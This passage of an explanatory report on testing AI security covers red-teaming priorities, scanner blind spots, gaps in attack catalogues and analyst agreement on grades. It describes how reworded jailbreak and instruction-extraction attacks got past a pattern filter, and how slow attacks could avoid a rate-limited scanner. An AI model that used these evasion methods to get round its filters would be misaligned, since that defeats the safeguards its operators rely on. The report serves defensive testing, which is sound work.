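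Only two priorities, sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of agents, made the top ten in both rankings. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI first for importance, but it didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Specifications for high-quality red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. Better specifications for testing may therefore be a good use of a small budget.

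Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security assessments, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and also that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, including the one on red teaming. The research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Those steps help, but 14 people chosen differently might still have produced a different order.

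Governments can also pay to fill gaps directly. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced GARD, a programme to develop defences against adversarial examples and common tools for evaluating those defences. A later programme, SABER, aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions. The change of focus makes sense, because an army needs people who can test a working vehicle in the field, and a good attack on image files doesn't meet that need.

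### When a filled cell is wrong

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how a scanner can make a threat look covered when it isn't. Maiorano built four small servers that imitated chatbots with different defences, then ran a scanner against them with 17 basic attacks on language models. The scanner reported 12 jailbreak findings on the server with no defences and none on a server that blocked eight suspicious patterns of text.

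Maiorano then had a language model reword a larger set of attacks without changing their purpose. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Anyone who had filled in the jailbreak row after the original scan would have had to reassess it.

Another server had no jailbreak filter, only limits on use, such as a maximum of five requests a second. The scanner reported no jailbreaks there either, apparently because the request limit cut it off before its attacks could work. An attacker who sent one message a second would have stayed under that limit and met no filter. These servers were simple imitations, so the percentages are weak evidence about real products, but the same mistake could happen with any scanner that sends its attacks too quickly.

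Testers can guard against this by first running each tool on a copy of the system with a known weakness and the defences switched off. If the tool misses the weakness, its failure to find anything in the real system is not evidence that the system is secure. If it finds the weakness, the testers can switch on one defence at a time, reword the attacks, slow them down, and check the logs to confirm that the attacks reached the model.

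OWASP AI Exchange recommends deciding in advance which layers of an agent to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. Testers should report any threat category they left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". The boiler company's report would have to state that nobody tested for jailbreaks in Polish, instead of leaving the row out and letting readers assume everything was fine.

### Attacks that no list contains

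A catalogue can list only attacks that its compilers know about and consider relevant. A test based on a current list can still be incomplete. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes supply-chain attacks and poisoning, but Maiorano's experiment covered only five of the ten, because the imitation servers had no training data or supply chain to attack.

To find gaps in the list of attacks, analysts can add a row for open-ended red teaming and record whether each successful attack fits an existing row. If the testers find 40 successful attacks and six fit nowhere, the list is missing about 15% of what this team can find. The figure doesn't cover attacks the team never thought of, but a high figure is a clear sign that the list needs more rows. Analysts can also reread the catalogue after each update and add new rows, graded "none" until someone has evidence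 for a higher grade.

### Analysts who disagree

Grading takes judgement, and ETSI's two tables show that even a single report can give two answers. A company can measure the problem by having two analysts grade every row separately. Suppose they grade 40 rows and agree on 28, or 70%. If each gave 20 rows "none", 12 "claimed", 6 "demonstrated" and 2 the top grade, they would agree on about 36.5% of rows by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

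kappa = (0.70 - 0.365) / (1 - 0.365) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.53 is too low for the company to rely on a one-grade difference when deciding which gap to close first.

The analysts can settle many disagreements by attaching evidence to each grade: the test result, tool version, component type and date. If they still disagree, the lower grade should stand until a test justifies the higher one. The date also shows when a grade is too old to rely on. A measurement of Garak from late 2024 could have justified "demonstrated" at the time, but a company that installs a new version in December 2026 should measure it again.
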